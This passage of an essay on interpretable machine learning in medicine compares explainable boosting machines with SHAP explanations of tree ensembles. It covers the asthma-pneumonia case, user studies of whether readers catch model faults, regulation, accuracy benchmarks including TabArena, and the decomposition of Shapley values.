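| 200 patients with asthma | 10 | 20 |
| 1,800 other patients | 198 | 180 |
| All 2,000 patients | 208 | 200 |

Deaths among the asthmatic patients double, yet the model performs slightly better overall. The researchers would find the harm only if they analyzed asthmatic patients separately, and even then a difference of ten deaths could be due to chance. So a trial protects patients better when someone already suspects which of them are in danger. Either an EBM's asthma term or a SHAP plot of the same feature could have raised that suspicion before any patient went home.

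Those who favour testing can reply, without relying on a trial, that the model correctly predicted who would die given the care that hospitals provide. The mistake would be to use those predictions to judge who would be safe without that care. A hospital should therefore treat a model like a drug with a list of approved uses, and allow it only for decisions on which someone has tested it. The unrepaired pneumonia model might be useful for finding patients who do badly under usual care and need more care.

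Those who favor testing can also use the asthma case to argue against editing models. Treatment affected the outcomes of all the patients in the records, not just those with asthma. Correcting one term because it looks wrong leaves in place every distortion that looks plausible, and may make people too confident in the edited model. This is a serious concern because Lengerich and colleagues found oddities in the curves for ordinary blood tests. Even a simple model could learn that asthma without intensive care is dangerous if the records included treatments in enough detail, but the Pittsburgh team had no such records.

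Grote, who prefers models with interpretability built in, doubts that trials of models are as similar to drug trials as London suggests. A drug that works in a trial often works about as well elsewhere if the trial included the relevant kinds of patient. A model can fail in another hospital in the same city because the staff label data differently or use different equipment. One model detected diabetic eye disease better than specialists during its development, but at a hospital in Thailand poor lighting left many of the images unusable. Models that use tabular data don't depend on lighting, but differences in how hospitals code their data can still cause errors. The pneumonia database recorded normal heart rates as zero, so a model trained on it would handle normal heart rates incorrectly at any hospital that entered the real numbers.

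This objection is at least as much a reason for more testing as for more reading. An EBM's graphs might show a hospital that zero had a special meaning, but they wouldn't show what the hospital's own database contained. Supporters of testing ask for validation on several datasets before use and repeated checks afterwards. Grote's other objection is harder to answer with more tests. A trial gives an average, but a doctor with one unusual patient has to decide whether to overrule the model. Without knowing what the prediction depends on, the doctor may have little choice but to defer to it.

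Developers rarely meet even the easier standard. According to Marconi and Cabitza (2025), fewer than 4% of machine-learning studies in leading medical informatics journals include external validation. Many hospitals must therefore choose between models that nobody has tested properly. Reading the model is then an easy precaution, but its effectiveness depends on what readers notice.

### Reviewing a model before anyone uses it

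Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), tested whether data scientists could use these tools to find faults. They took American census data from 1994, trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000, and planted the kinds of problem that data scientists had described in interviews. Eleven people at a large technology company then explored the data, six using an EBM with its graphs and five using boosted trees with SHAP plots. The researchers asked each person questions that pointed towards the problems, and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

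| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38 | 4 |
| One type of employer entered under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded in two separate columns | 3 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| A model from 1994 applied to the present | 10 |
| Too few misclassified cases to show how to improve the model | 8 |

The false ages most closely resemble a fault in a medical model. The researchers had entered 38 as the age of a tenth of the high earners, so predicted income spiked at that age. Caruana's team had noticed a similar oddity in the heart rate curve of the pneumonia model. Seven of the eleven participants accepted the income spike. One who was using the EBM wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6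 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, each of whom saw either the EBM or the SHAP plots. For about half of them, the researchers had scrambled the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People with the EBM answered more questions about the plots correctly than people with SHAP and found the task less demanding. The scrambled plots also lowered confidence in the model more among people with the EBM than among people with SHAP. But few people in any group said they were suspicious, and about two-thirds of all participants leaned towards calling the model ready for use.

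The survey results favour EBMs over SHAP for readability, but the plots described different models, though both were about 90% accurate, and the research team included Caruana and other developers of the EBM software. Their involvement makes the results that are unflattering to EBMs more believable. Most of the professionals surveyed missed a fault that was visible in the graphs in front of them.

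Doctors might do better with medical data, since they know what a curve ought to look like. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, asked twelve doctors at a German university hospital to review part of such a model. The model predicted deaths in intensive care from 34 features and had 34 curves and 34 heat maps. The researchers picked eight of these 68 graphs, four that agreed with medical knowledge and four that contradicted it. After watching a ten-minute video, the doctors read values off each graph, judged statements about it and decided whether to keep it in the model.

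The doctors read values correctly 91% of the time and judged 83% of the statements correctly, where guessing would have given about 50%. Specialists scored 89% on the statements and trainees 78%. The doctors mostly felt certain they understood the graphs. They complained about curves that fluctuated, heat maps with only faint patterns, and odd values at the extremes.

But the doctors hardly agreed on which graphs to keep. Their agreement scored 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Some kept most of the graphs and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only the graphs that matched their medical knowledge. The score is imprecise because there were only twelve doctors and eight graphs, and discussion might have brought them closer. Still, the disagreement is a problem for anyone who relies on medical review to make a model safe,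 because these doctors could read the graphs well enough and the repaired model would still have depended on who repaired it.

Neither study measured whether reviewing a model improves patient care. The graphs did help the researchers find and remove 157 implausible measurements while preparing the German study.

### Reading at the moment of decision

A doctor who sees a prediction during a shift has less time than a reviewer and a different task, which is to recognise when the model is wrong about this patient. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) studied this task with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its output, and the number of features also varied.

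As Kaur and colleagues summarise the results, people found it easier to predict what a model with few features would do, but seeing inside it didn't make them more willing to follow it. When the model made a serious mistake, people who could see the weights were less likely to notice, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This was the simplest kind of glass-box model, with far fewer terms than a typical EBM. The participants were not experts and had no patients at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals. But the finding is a reason not to assume that showing doctors more of a model makes them better at catching its errors.

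*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays, and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. An AI model offered its own judgement. In some cases the researchers had made the model systematically biased, for example so that it overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, which shaded the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly influenced the model.

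| Help from the model | Change in diagnostic accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The biased model lowered their accuracy much more than the ordinary one raised it, and the explanations had too small an effect to rule out chance. This is good evidence that image explanations do not reliably protect doctors from a bad model. It is weaker evidence about SHAP or EBMs, because shading on an X-ray shows which area affected the prediction but not what about that area mattered, whereas a long bar labelled "age" would at least name the feature responsible. Doctors in a hurry might or might not act on that information.

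The operating-room study by Lundberg's team is closer in that respect, because the anaesthesiologists saw Shapley values for tabular data, but no group saw the predicted risk alone. As of 2023, Grote knew of no study that had tested whether post-hoc explanations benefit clinicians in realistic clinical settings.

### A current project in maternity care

Baby Coming You Ready, a screening programme for Aboriginal mothers in Western Australia, plans to use an EBM to start conversations between midwives and mothers. It was designed with Aboriginal women, Elders and midwives. Each mother looks through pictures on a tablet, with an Aboriginal voice-over, and picks those that fit her life, including her strengths and worries. In the pilot, some staff still relied on a single risk score. Wang, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026), in *The world’s oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable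 generative AI*, built a model to draw attention to the rest of the mothers' answers.

The team had records from 288 mothers at six sites, with 345 variables each. A random forest ranked the variables, and then the programme's researchers and health practitioners narrowed the top 31 to 20. The EBM uses these to predict whether a mother scores 12 or more on a five-question scale of psychological distress. The team repeated the experiment with three different training and test splits. They also tried adding artificial records, generated from the training data, to make up for the small sample.

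| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.851 |
| Support vector machine | 0.876 |
| Random forest | 0.918 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.929 |
| EBM | 0.933 |
| EBM with artificial records | 0.934 |

The EBM and gradient boosting performed too similarly to rank with so few mothers. Adding the artificial records barely changed the AUC but raised the share of correct classifications from 84% to 87%. The team chose the 20 variables before dividing the data, which let the test mothers influence the choice, so all the figures may be somewhat too high.

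The most influential feature was how often a mother blamed herself, followed by loneliness and how often she felt she made her family proud. A prototype dashboard shows the answers that raised or lowered one mother's predicted risk, next to the programme's pictures. Under the proposed procedure, the midwife would go through these with the mother, ask whether they fit her experience and let her set the priorities. The mother would then check the explanation herself, which no study of average accuracy provides for. She could reject it as a description of her life even if it described the model perfectly.

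So far the project has measured only how well the model predicts in its own pilot data and how stable its explanations are. It has not tested the model at a new site, and it can't hold back one of the six sites as a test because the records don't show which site they came from. Nobody has measured whether the dashboard improves trust, referrals or mothers' health. The model is not in clinical use. Wang and colleagues call explainability "a necessary but insufficient condition for safe clinical use" and want external validation, a prospective evaluation and continued Aboriginal control before the model is used clinically.

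### What regulators and journals ask for

None of the main rules requires a glass-box model. Grote notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats clinical machine-learning models as medical devices, in a category similar to ultrasound or X-ray machines. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the American market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. Many of these devices were black boxes. The FDA was therefore requiring neither the readable models that Rudin wants nor, in most cases, the trials that London wants.

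American law does reward readability in one place. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis of its recommendations. That condition does not specify a type of model.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring an explanation. It classifies many clinical models as "high-risk" systems, which developers must make transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also provide instructions and allow for human oversight. An EBM would be an easy way to meet the transparency requirement, but the Act leaves the method open, so a developer could try to meet it with a well-documented tree ensemble. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has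 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

Researchers who publish a prediction model are expected to follow TRIPOD+AI, a guideline on what to report. A companion tool, PROBAST+AI, helps readers judge the risk of bias. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, say that both mainly address complete reporting of methods and bias, not interpretability. A paper on a black-box model can satisfy them if it properly reports the data, methods and performance.

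Zhang and colleagues would add three checks. Researchers should confirm that the explanations make clinical sense, repeat them on 1,000 resamples of the data to see whether the top features change, and ask whether each influential feature has a plausible causal role. They would accept post-hoc explanation on these terms, and would use a readable model as a benchmark when it predicts about as well.

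London's examples show the weakness of the third check. It would have caught the asthma pattern, because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But radical mastectomy had a plausible causal explanation, so a model that favoured it would have passed. The check is much more useful for finding features to investigate than for deciding which ones to trust.

### A trial that would decide the matter

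To find out whether reading a model helps patients, researchers would have to separate several factors that existing studies combine. They could randomly assign hospitals to five kinds of pneumonia care: usual care, a tree ensemble that shows only the predicted risk, the same ensemble with SHAP values, an EBM as trained, and the same EBM after doctors had reviewed and edited it. Both versions of the EBM would show only the predicted risk, so they would differ only in the doctors' review and edits.

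| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Usual care and the ensemble's risk figure alone | Whether the prediction helps |
| The ensemble with and without SHAP values | Whether the explanation adds anything |
| The EBM before and after review | Whether reading and repairing a model helps |
| The ensemble with SHAP values and the reviewed EBM | Which of the two does more for patients |

The main outcome would be deaths within 30 days, including deaths at home. The researchers would have to name in advance which patient groups they would analyze separately. These should include every group the reviewers flagged, such as people with asthma, and some they passed as safe, in case the review missed something. An independent safety board would need to see the reviewers' findings from the start. It could hardly allow doctors to send asthmatic patients home based on an EBM with a known fault,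 so for the worst faults the comparison would have to use simulated cases.

Such a trial would need about 15,000 patients in each group, or 75,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 11% to 10% at the usual level of significance. That is more than five times the size of the pneumonia dataset. Assigning whole hospitals to groups would raise the number further, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. Severe harm to a subgroup could be easier to detect. By the same calculation, about 430 asthmatic patients per group would be enough to detect a rise in their mortality from 5% to 10%.

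If patients did equally well with the ensemble's bare risk figure and with the reviewed EBM, both overall and in the flagged groups, London's side would have the stronger argument for this use. If the reviewed EBM prevented deaths that the unreviewed one caused, Caruana's advice to read and repair a model before using it would have the kind of support expected for a drug.

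## What the additive form costs in accuracy

No one has run such a trial, so the dispute over how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable depends on how well models predict outcomes in existing records. Many researchers assume that some accuracy is lost. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* (Habbous, Austin and colleagues, 2026) describes EBMs as methods that "sacrifice accuracy for explainability". Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, and Rudin and colleagues write that most machine-learning algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data.

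The additive form can lower or raise accuracy. An EBM normally leaves out many pairwise interactions and all interactions among three or more features, so it loses accuracy where those matter. But leaving them out also prevents the model from using them to fit noise, which helps when data are scarce.

### The hospital results of 2015

An early medical comparison came from the EBM's own developers. Caruana's team tested its additive model with pairwise terms against a random forest and boosted trees, and reported these AUCs:

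| Dataset | Additive model with pairs | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths | 0.858 | 0.846 | 0.849 |
| Hospital readmission | 0.783 | 0.767 | 0.784 |

The readable model scored highest on pneumonia and practically tied with boosting on readmission. A lead of 0.01 in AUC means a model correctly ranks one more of every hundred pairs of patients in which one had the outcome and the other did not.

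A gap of that size is also about as large as the chance error in a single AUC here. According to *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), 10.86% of the 14,199 pneumonia patients died. A test set of 4,352 patients would therefore contain about 473 deaths and 3,879 survivors. For an AUC of 0.858, a common approximation gives a standard error of

√(0.056 / 473 + 0.015 / 3,879) ≈ 0.011

Nearly all of this comes from the first term, because so few patients died. A different sample of 4,352 patients could easily have given an AUC of 0.84 or 0.88.

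The comparison between models is more precise than that, because they were all tested on the same patients and an unusually hard sample would have lowered every model's AUC. If the correlation between two models' AUCs across samples is 0.8 to 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.005 to 0.007. The additive model's lead of 0.009 over boosting is then less than two standard errors. The pneumonia result is good evidence that the additive form sacrificed little accuracy on these records, but weak evidence that it predicted better than boosting.

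### Later comparisons

Two hospital datasets are too few to show how additive models compare in general. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on twenty datasets. They used 68,500 runs to search widely for good settings for each model, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data. This is a modest claim, because a strict trade-off would mean that a more readable model always predicts worse, and some exceptions are enough to refute that. Readable models could still be a little worse on average.

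*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) reports the size of the differences on 40 yes/no prediction tasks, 24 with real data and 16 with artificial data containing known patterns. For each dataset, Krishnamoorthy held out a fifth of the rows at a time and chose every model's settings using only the rest. The comparison included RuleFit, which extracts rules from a tree ensemble and combines them in a short weighted sum. The last column gives each model's average rank among the six models in the study, where 1 would mean it always came first.

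| Model | AUC, real data | AUC, artificial data | Mean rank, all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.9080 | 0.9350 | 2.75 |
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 0.9295 | 2.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 0.9301 | 3.20 |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 0.9289 | 3.85 |

The EBM ranks first overall because of its results on the artificial datasets. On real data, LightGBM leads by 0.0014, or about one in 700 pairs of patients. Krishnamoorthy was promoting a competing readable method, so had no obvious reason to favor the EBM.

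The results on real datasets also suggest that making a model short can reduce accuracy more than making it additive. RuleFit used an average of 133 rules and other terms, while the EBM's tables had 2,278 cells, but RuleFit lost about 0.008 of AUC. The two counts aren't equivalent, since neighbouring cells form a curve that a reader can take in at a glance. Someone who shares Rudin's preference for sparse models may therefore lose more accuracy than someone who accepts Caruana's many graphs.

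Habbous and colleagues used Ontario health records to predict which of 12,080,801 adults would die during 2022, when 1.0% of them died. They tested the models on 3.6 million of these adults, a sample large enough to make chance error in the AUCs a minor concern. The precision-recall area summarises what share of the people a model flags die, as the cutoff is lowered to catch more of the deaths. Guessing would score 0.01. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed death rates across 100 risk groups.

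| Model | AUC | Precision-recall area | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.933 | 0.281 | 0.03 |
| EBM with 20 pairs | 0.931 | 0.268 | 0.08 |
| XGBoost | 0.930 | 0.270 | 0.10 |
| Logistic regression | 0.926 | 0.256 | 0.22 |
| Random forest | 0.921 | 0.268 | 0.21 |

CatBoost was best on all three measures. Its lead over the EBM was only 0.002 in AUC but more noticeable on the other two measures, which shows that two models can rank people almost equally well overall and still predict different risks. The differences in calibration are small in practice, however. When the team applied its CatBoost model to people alive in 2024, the calibration error was 0.08 points, the same as the EBM's on the 2022 data. Two years of population change apparently increased CatBoost's calibration error as much as choosing the EBM would have.

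The comparison may slightly understate the EBM's accuracy. The team lacked the computing power to search systematically for good settings, and it stopped the EBM after at most 1,000 rounds of boosting, whereas the software's default limit is 50,000. EBMs stopped after 50 rounds had AUCs of only 0.926 or 0.927, no better in practice than logistic regression, whether they had 15 pairs or none. Training an EBM too briefly can therefore make the additive form look less accurate than it is.

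### TabArena

The broadest test is *TabArena*, a benchmark with a public leaderboard that its maintainers keep updating. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They removed duplicates, artificial data, tables made from images and tables with fewer than 500 training rows, among others. Of the 51 tasks, 38 involve predicting a category and 13 a number.

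The benchmark runs most methods with their default settings and with 200 random alternatives. It then scores the default version, the best single version, and a weighted average of several versions, labeled "tuned and ensembled". The EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to try, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain its results.

TabArena ranks methods by Elo rating, a system from chess. If the EBM has rating R and its rival has rating R′, the EBM's expected share of wins is

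1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R) / 400))

A 400-point lead corresponds to winning on 91% of datasets. The maintainers fixed the default random forest at 1,000 points. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give the standings for October 2026, when the leaderboard had 99 entries:

| Method | Elo | Expected wins for the EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (default) | 1,957 | 2% |
| LightGBM (tuned and ensembled) | 1,411 | 29% |
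| CatBoost (tuned and ensembled) | 1,400 | 30% |
| XGBoost (tuned and ensembled) | 1,359 | 35% |
| EBM (tuned and ensembled) | 1,254 | – |
| Random forest (tuned and ensembled) | 1,173 | 61% |
| Linear or logistic regression (tuned and ensembled) | 988 | 82% |

Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a large network pretrained on many tables, usually artificial ones. Given a new table, it uses the rows with known outcomes to predict the rest, without the usual training on that table.

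Among the older methods, the EBM ranks between random forests and boosted trees. Its rating is 105 points below XGBoost's, a gap larger than the error margins on the two ratings, so boosted trees win more often. On this evidence, the claim that there is no trade-off is wrong for typical tabular data, though the EBM still beats XGBoost about a third of the time.

Tuning accounts for much of the gap. With default settings, the EBM scores 1,192, XGBoost 1,209 and LightGBM 1,184, so the three are about level. Only CatBoost, at 1,361, is clearly ahead without tuning. A hospital team that trains XGBoost once with default settings probably gains no accuracy over an EBM.

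The tuned and ensembled EBM is still an EBM, but it is also harder to read than a single one because it contains every feature pair that any of its members used. The best single EBM scores 1,220, which gives it about a 31% chance of beating the ensembled XGBoost.

### What a ranking hides

An Elo rating counts a win by 0.0001 as much as a win by 0.1. For example, model A might beat model B by 0.001 of AUC on nine datasets and lose by 0.05 on the tenth. A's 90% win rate corresponds to an Elo lead of about 380 points, even though B's average AUC is 0.004 higher. A hospital with data like the tenth dataset would do much better with B.

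TabArena also reports improvability, which takes into account the size of the gap between methods. It is the percentage by which the best method on each dataset would reduce a given method's error, averaged over the datasets. On the 38 classification tasks, improvability is 22.1% for the tuned and ensembled EBM, 20.1% for XGBoost, 19.3% for LightGBM and 5.7% for Kumo-Tabular.

A rough conversion turns these figures into AUCs. For yes/no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC, so an EBM with an AUC of 0.80 has an error of 0.200. Reducing that by 22.1% gives 0.156 for the best method. XGBoost's error must then be 0.156 / (1 − 0.201) = 0.195, since reducing it by 20.1% has to give the same 0.156. On this calculation, the four AUCs would be:

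| Method | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|
| EBM | 0.800 |
| XGBoost | 0.805 |
| LightGBM | 0.807 |
| Kumo-Tabular | 0.835 |

The loss relative to boosted trees is then 0.005 to 0.007, somewhat more than Krishnamoorthy found on real data but still less than one pair of patients in a hundred. The foundation model's lead is about five times as large.

These are only estimates. An average over datasets need not hold for any one of them, and TabArena uses a different error measure for tasks with more than two categories. Datasets with near-perfect predictions can also inflate the percentages, since raising the AUC from 0.990 to 0.995 halves the error. Deaths in hospital are not that predictable, so the gaps on clinical data may well be smaller.

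### When the loss is large

The additive form loses more accuracy when the outcome is a number. On TabArena's 13 regression tasks, the tuned and ensembled EBM has a rating of 1,150, below the random forest at 1,183 and far below XGBoost at 1,444. It would beat XGBoost only about 16% of the time, and the improvability figures imply that its error is about 6% higher. With so few datasets, the EBM's rating is uncertain by well over 100 points, but even at the upper end of that range it would probably rank below XGBoost.

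Billa and colleagues compared readable models only with one another. They found EBMs among the top performers on 137 regression datasets, but no consistent ranking on 79 classification datasets. An EBM can be one of the best readable models for regression and still be much less accurate than a boosted ensemble.

When an EBM is much less accurate than boosted trees, a likely reason is that the data contain strong interactions that its terms can't represent. But interactions between pairs of features can favor the EBM. In one of Krishnamoorthy's artificial datasets, the outcome depended on two interacting pairs among 100 features. The EBM had an AUC of 0.956, compared with 0.881 for XGBoost and 0.870 for LightGBM. A boosted tree chooses one split at a time, and a split on one member of such a pair may look useless until the tree has also split on the other. The EBM scores each pair as a unit,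 so it can find the combination directly.

Another dataset used odd-or-even patterns across two groups of three features, which pairwise terms miss completely. But every model in the study, including the boosted ensembles, scored between 0.50 and 0.52, close to guessing. So the EBM is much less accurate than boosted trees only when three or more features interact and the first splits already improve predictions a little, which lets the trees learn the rest of the interaction split by split.

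Used-car prices may be an example. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 1,538 listings for the Fiat 500 and reported that prices varied by location differently for sport models than for other models. An EBM can map prices by longitude and latitude, but it needs a three-feature term to have a separate map for each type of car. The medical equivalent would be a treatment threshold that depends on two other measurements. Such effects surely exist, but a model needs many patients with each combination of values to learn them, and there are often too few deaths for that. This may partly explain why the EBM has lost so little accuracy on hospital data.

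### Taking interactions from a foundation model

Jia and colleagues, who include Caruana and Lengerich, have tried to recover some of the lost accuracy without giving up the additive form. Their method, TabDistill, uses a foundation model to choose the EBM's interactions in place of FAST, the software's usual pair-scoring method. It works in four steps:

1. Give the table to the foundation model TabPFN.
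2. For each row, hide many different combinations of features and record how the model's output changes.
3. Work out from these changes which groups of two or three features matter jointly.
4. Count how often each group turns up across the rows, and give the most frequent ones to an EBM as its interaction terms.

The foundation model is used only to suggest which terms to include in the EBM. The EBM learns those terms from the data, and the foundation model makes no predictions for patients. A bad suggestion can therefore waste a term, but the reader can still see everything the EBM uses.

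The researchers tested TabDistill on 35 regression and 44 classification datasets, all with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features. They ranked nine ways of choosing interactions, seven of them variants of TabDistill. On regression tasks, the main version had an average rank of 3.52 for the typical size of its errors, against 4.64 for FAST. The results for AUC on classification tasks were less clear:

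| Number of interactions | TabDistill, average rank | FAST, average rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 4.05 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 4.66 |
| 5 | 4.11 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 3.66 |
| 8 | 3.59 | 3.77 |

TabDistill clearly helps when the EBM is limited to a few interactions, which is also when the model is easiest to read. With five or more, the two methods are about equal. This makes sense for small tables, because nine features form only 36 pairs and the EBM software now keeps 27 of them by default, so the choice of pairs hardly matters. TabDistill should be more useful on wide hospital tables, but the test included none, and they would take far more computation. Up to 500 model runs for each of the 14,199 pneumonia patients would total about seven million.

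On one group of regression datasets, EBMs with four interactions from TabDistill had an average rank of 2.37 among six models for squared error, ahead of XGBoost at 3.30 but behind TabPFN itself at 1.63. Average ranks don't show whether the improvement is large enough to matter. Some of TabDistill's gain may also come from three-feature terms, which make the model somewhat harder to read.

### Whether tree ensembles are still the right comparison

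When the argument between Rudin and the supporters of SHAP took shape, boosted trees were the most accurate choice for most tables, but they no longer are. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that foundation models led TabArena, which had 109 entries, on 16 November 2026. These models need no tuning, and many are fast enough for clinical use. Among the ten best entries, the typical time to predict 1,000 rows ranged from under a tenth of a second to just over eight seconds.

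Kumo-Tabular's lead over LightGBM is smaller on BeyondArena, a newer benchmark of 142 datasets that includes larger tables and tests on later time periods or on groups absent from the training data. Kumo-Tabular scores 1,429 points there and LightGBM 1,150. LightGBM would beat it on about 17% of datasets, compared with 4% on TabArena. The smaller lead is probably the better guide for hospitals, because they always use a model on later patients than those in its training data. BeyondArena has no EBM entry.

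Cheng and colleagues removed artificial tables from the pretraining of their own foundation model if the outcome was too hard to predict. They warn that the model may therefore do less well on real data with a weak signal. This is another reason for caution with medical data, because the signal for many clinical outcomes is weak.

Even so, foundation models weaken the usual case for a tree ensemble with SHAP. Someone who rejects an EBM because accuracy comes first gains perhaps 0.005 of AUC by choosing XGBoost, but may give up several times as much by not choosing a foundation model. Insisting on a readable model now means giving up more accuracy than it used to, because the best black boxes have improved. The claim by Rudin and colleagues that most algorithms perform similarly on tabular data was closer to the truth in 2021 than it is now.

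Foundation models are also harder to explain, because TreeSHAP works only on trees and the sampling methods that could replace it are much slower. A hospital would have to keep past patients' records available, because the model uses them each time it makes predictions. Tree ensembles may therefore remain a reasonable compromise for people who want fast attributions without sampling error, though the reasons are convenience and explanation more than accuracy.

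### How much accuracy would justify a less readable model

There seems to be no agreed answer, and AUC alone can't give one, because it measures how well a model ranks pairs of patients, while doctors make decisions about individual patients. An invented example translates AUC into deaths. Of 1,000 patients, 100 will die without extra help. The hospital can closely monitor only 100 patients, so it picks those with the highest predicted risk. Suppose that the risk scores of survivors and of those who die follow bell curves of equal width, and that close monitoring saves one in ten of the monitored patients who would otherwise die.

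| Model | AUC | Patients monitored who would otherwise die | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.800 | 38.3 | 3.83 |
| XGBoost | 0.805 | 39.1 | 3.91 |
| Foundation model | 0.835 | 43.8 | 4.38 |

Choosing XGBoost over the EBM would save about one more life for every 13,000 patients, while choosing the foundation model would save one more for every 1,800. The second gain would be hard to dismiss in a large hospital system, if it is real and carries over to that system's patients.

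A hidden fault could easily do more harm than the EBM's lower accuracy. In the earlier trial example, a model that sent asthmatic patients home caused ten extra deaths among 2,000 patients, or five per 1,000. That is about nine times the foundation model's gain and almost seventy times XGBoost's. If these were the only considerations, the EBM would be a better choice than the foundation model as long as reading it lowered the chance of such a fault by more than about 11 percentage points. A reduction of 1.5 points would be enough to make it a better choice than XGBoost.

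Nobody knows the real figure, which depends on how often models contain faults that serious, how often readers notice them, and how many of the same faults SHAP or a good trial would have exposed anyway. Data scientists overlooked the false ages in the census data, so there is little reason to assume that reading catches most faults. But reading would need to catch only very few to justify preferring an EBM to XGBoost.

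How the prediction is used also matters. Habbous and colleagues had good reason to choose CatBoost for their Ontario score, because they intended it mainly for adjusting statistical studies, where no one uses it to decide a patient's treatment. They also describe a hospital program that referred patients for a palliative care consultation when their predicted risk of dying within a year passed a threshold. The referral left out the score because the clinical staff were responsible for deciding on care. A missing explanation does less harm in that program than in a system that sends people home, although it could still hide why some patients are never referred.

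Better data can improve accuracy about as much as a different model can. Rudin and colleagues argue that researchers should expect to revise their measures of both accuracy and interpretability as they work, whereas a benchmark keeps the data fixed. In Ontario, replacing the EBM with CatBoost raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.268 to 0.281, and adding more detailed records of cancer type, kidney function and hospital visits raised it to 0.290. An ordinary test prompted the team to add these records, although Rudin might expect such improvements to come from reading a model. Among people with a predicted risk of 70% or more, fewer had died than the model predicted, and the team suspected that the model needed data on which cancers they had.

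## Whether post-hoc explanations describe what the ensemble computes

The case for explaining a tree ensemble afterwards depends partly on accuracy, but it also assumes that the explanation correctly describes the ensemble. SHAP is always correct in one sense, because a patient's SHAP values and the baseline add up to the prediction. But a doctor or a reviewer usually also wants to know how the model would respond to a different patient, and values that add up correctly may not show that.

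### Two models with the same explanation

The earlier fever-and-cough model outputs 1 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Half the patients have each symptom, independently of the other. Compare this joint model with an additive one:

score = −0.5 + 0.75 × fever + 0.75 × cough

Both models have an average output of 0.25. Their outputs and SHAP values are:

| Patient | Joint model: output | Fever | Cough | Additive model: output | Fever | Cough |
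|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Fever only | 0 | 0.125 | −0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| Cough only | 0 | −0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 | −0.375 | 0.375 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.5 | −0.375 | −0.375 |

For a patient with both symptoms, the two explanations are identical. If the cough cleared up, the joint model's output would fall from 1 to 0, and the additive model's from 1 to 0.25. A doctor couldn't tell from the explanation which fall to expect, and the 0.375 for cough doesn't match either one.

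The other rows do distinguish the models. Having a fever always contributes 0.375 in the additive model, but contributes 0.375 or 0.125 in the joint model, depending on whether the patient also has a cough. SHAP values for many patients therefore reveal much more about a model than SHAP values for one. SHAP interaction values would distinguish the two models even for the patient with both symptoms, since the interaction is 0.25 in the joint model and zero in the additive one.

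### When SHAP recovers a GAM's curves

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, worked out exactly what a Shapley value contains. Any model's output can be written as a constant plus a main effect for each feature, a term for each pair, a term for each group of three, and so on. The Shapley value of feature i is then

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

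Each interaction is divided evenly among its features. For the patient with both symptoms, fever's value is 0.25 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.375 in the joint model and 0.375 + 0 = 0.375 in the additive model, so a reader who sees only the total can't tell how much of it comes from the interaction. Even a feature the model relies on heavily can have a value of zero if its interactions have opposite signs and cancel out.

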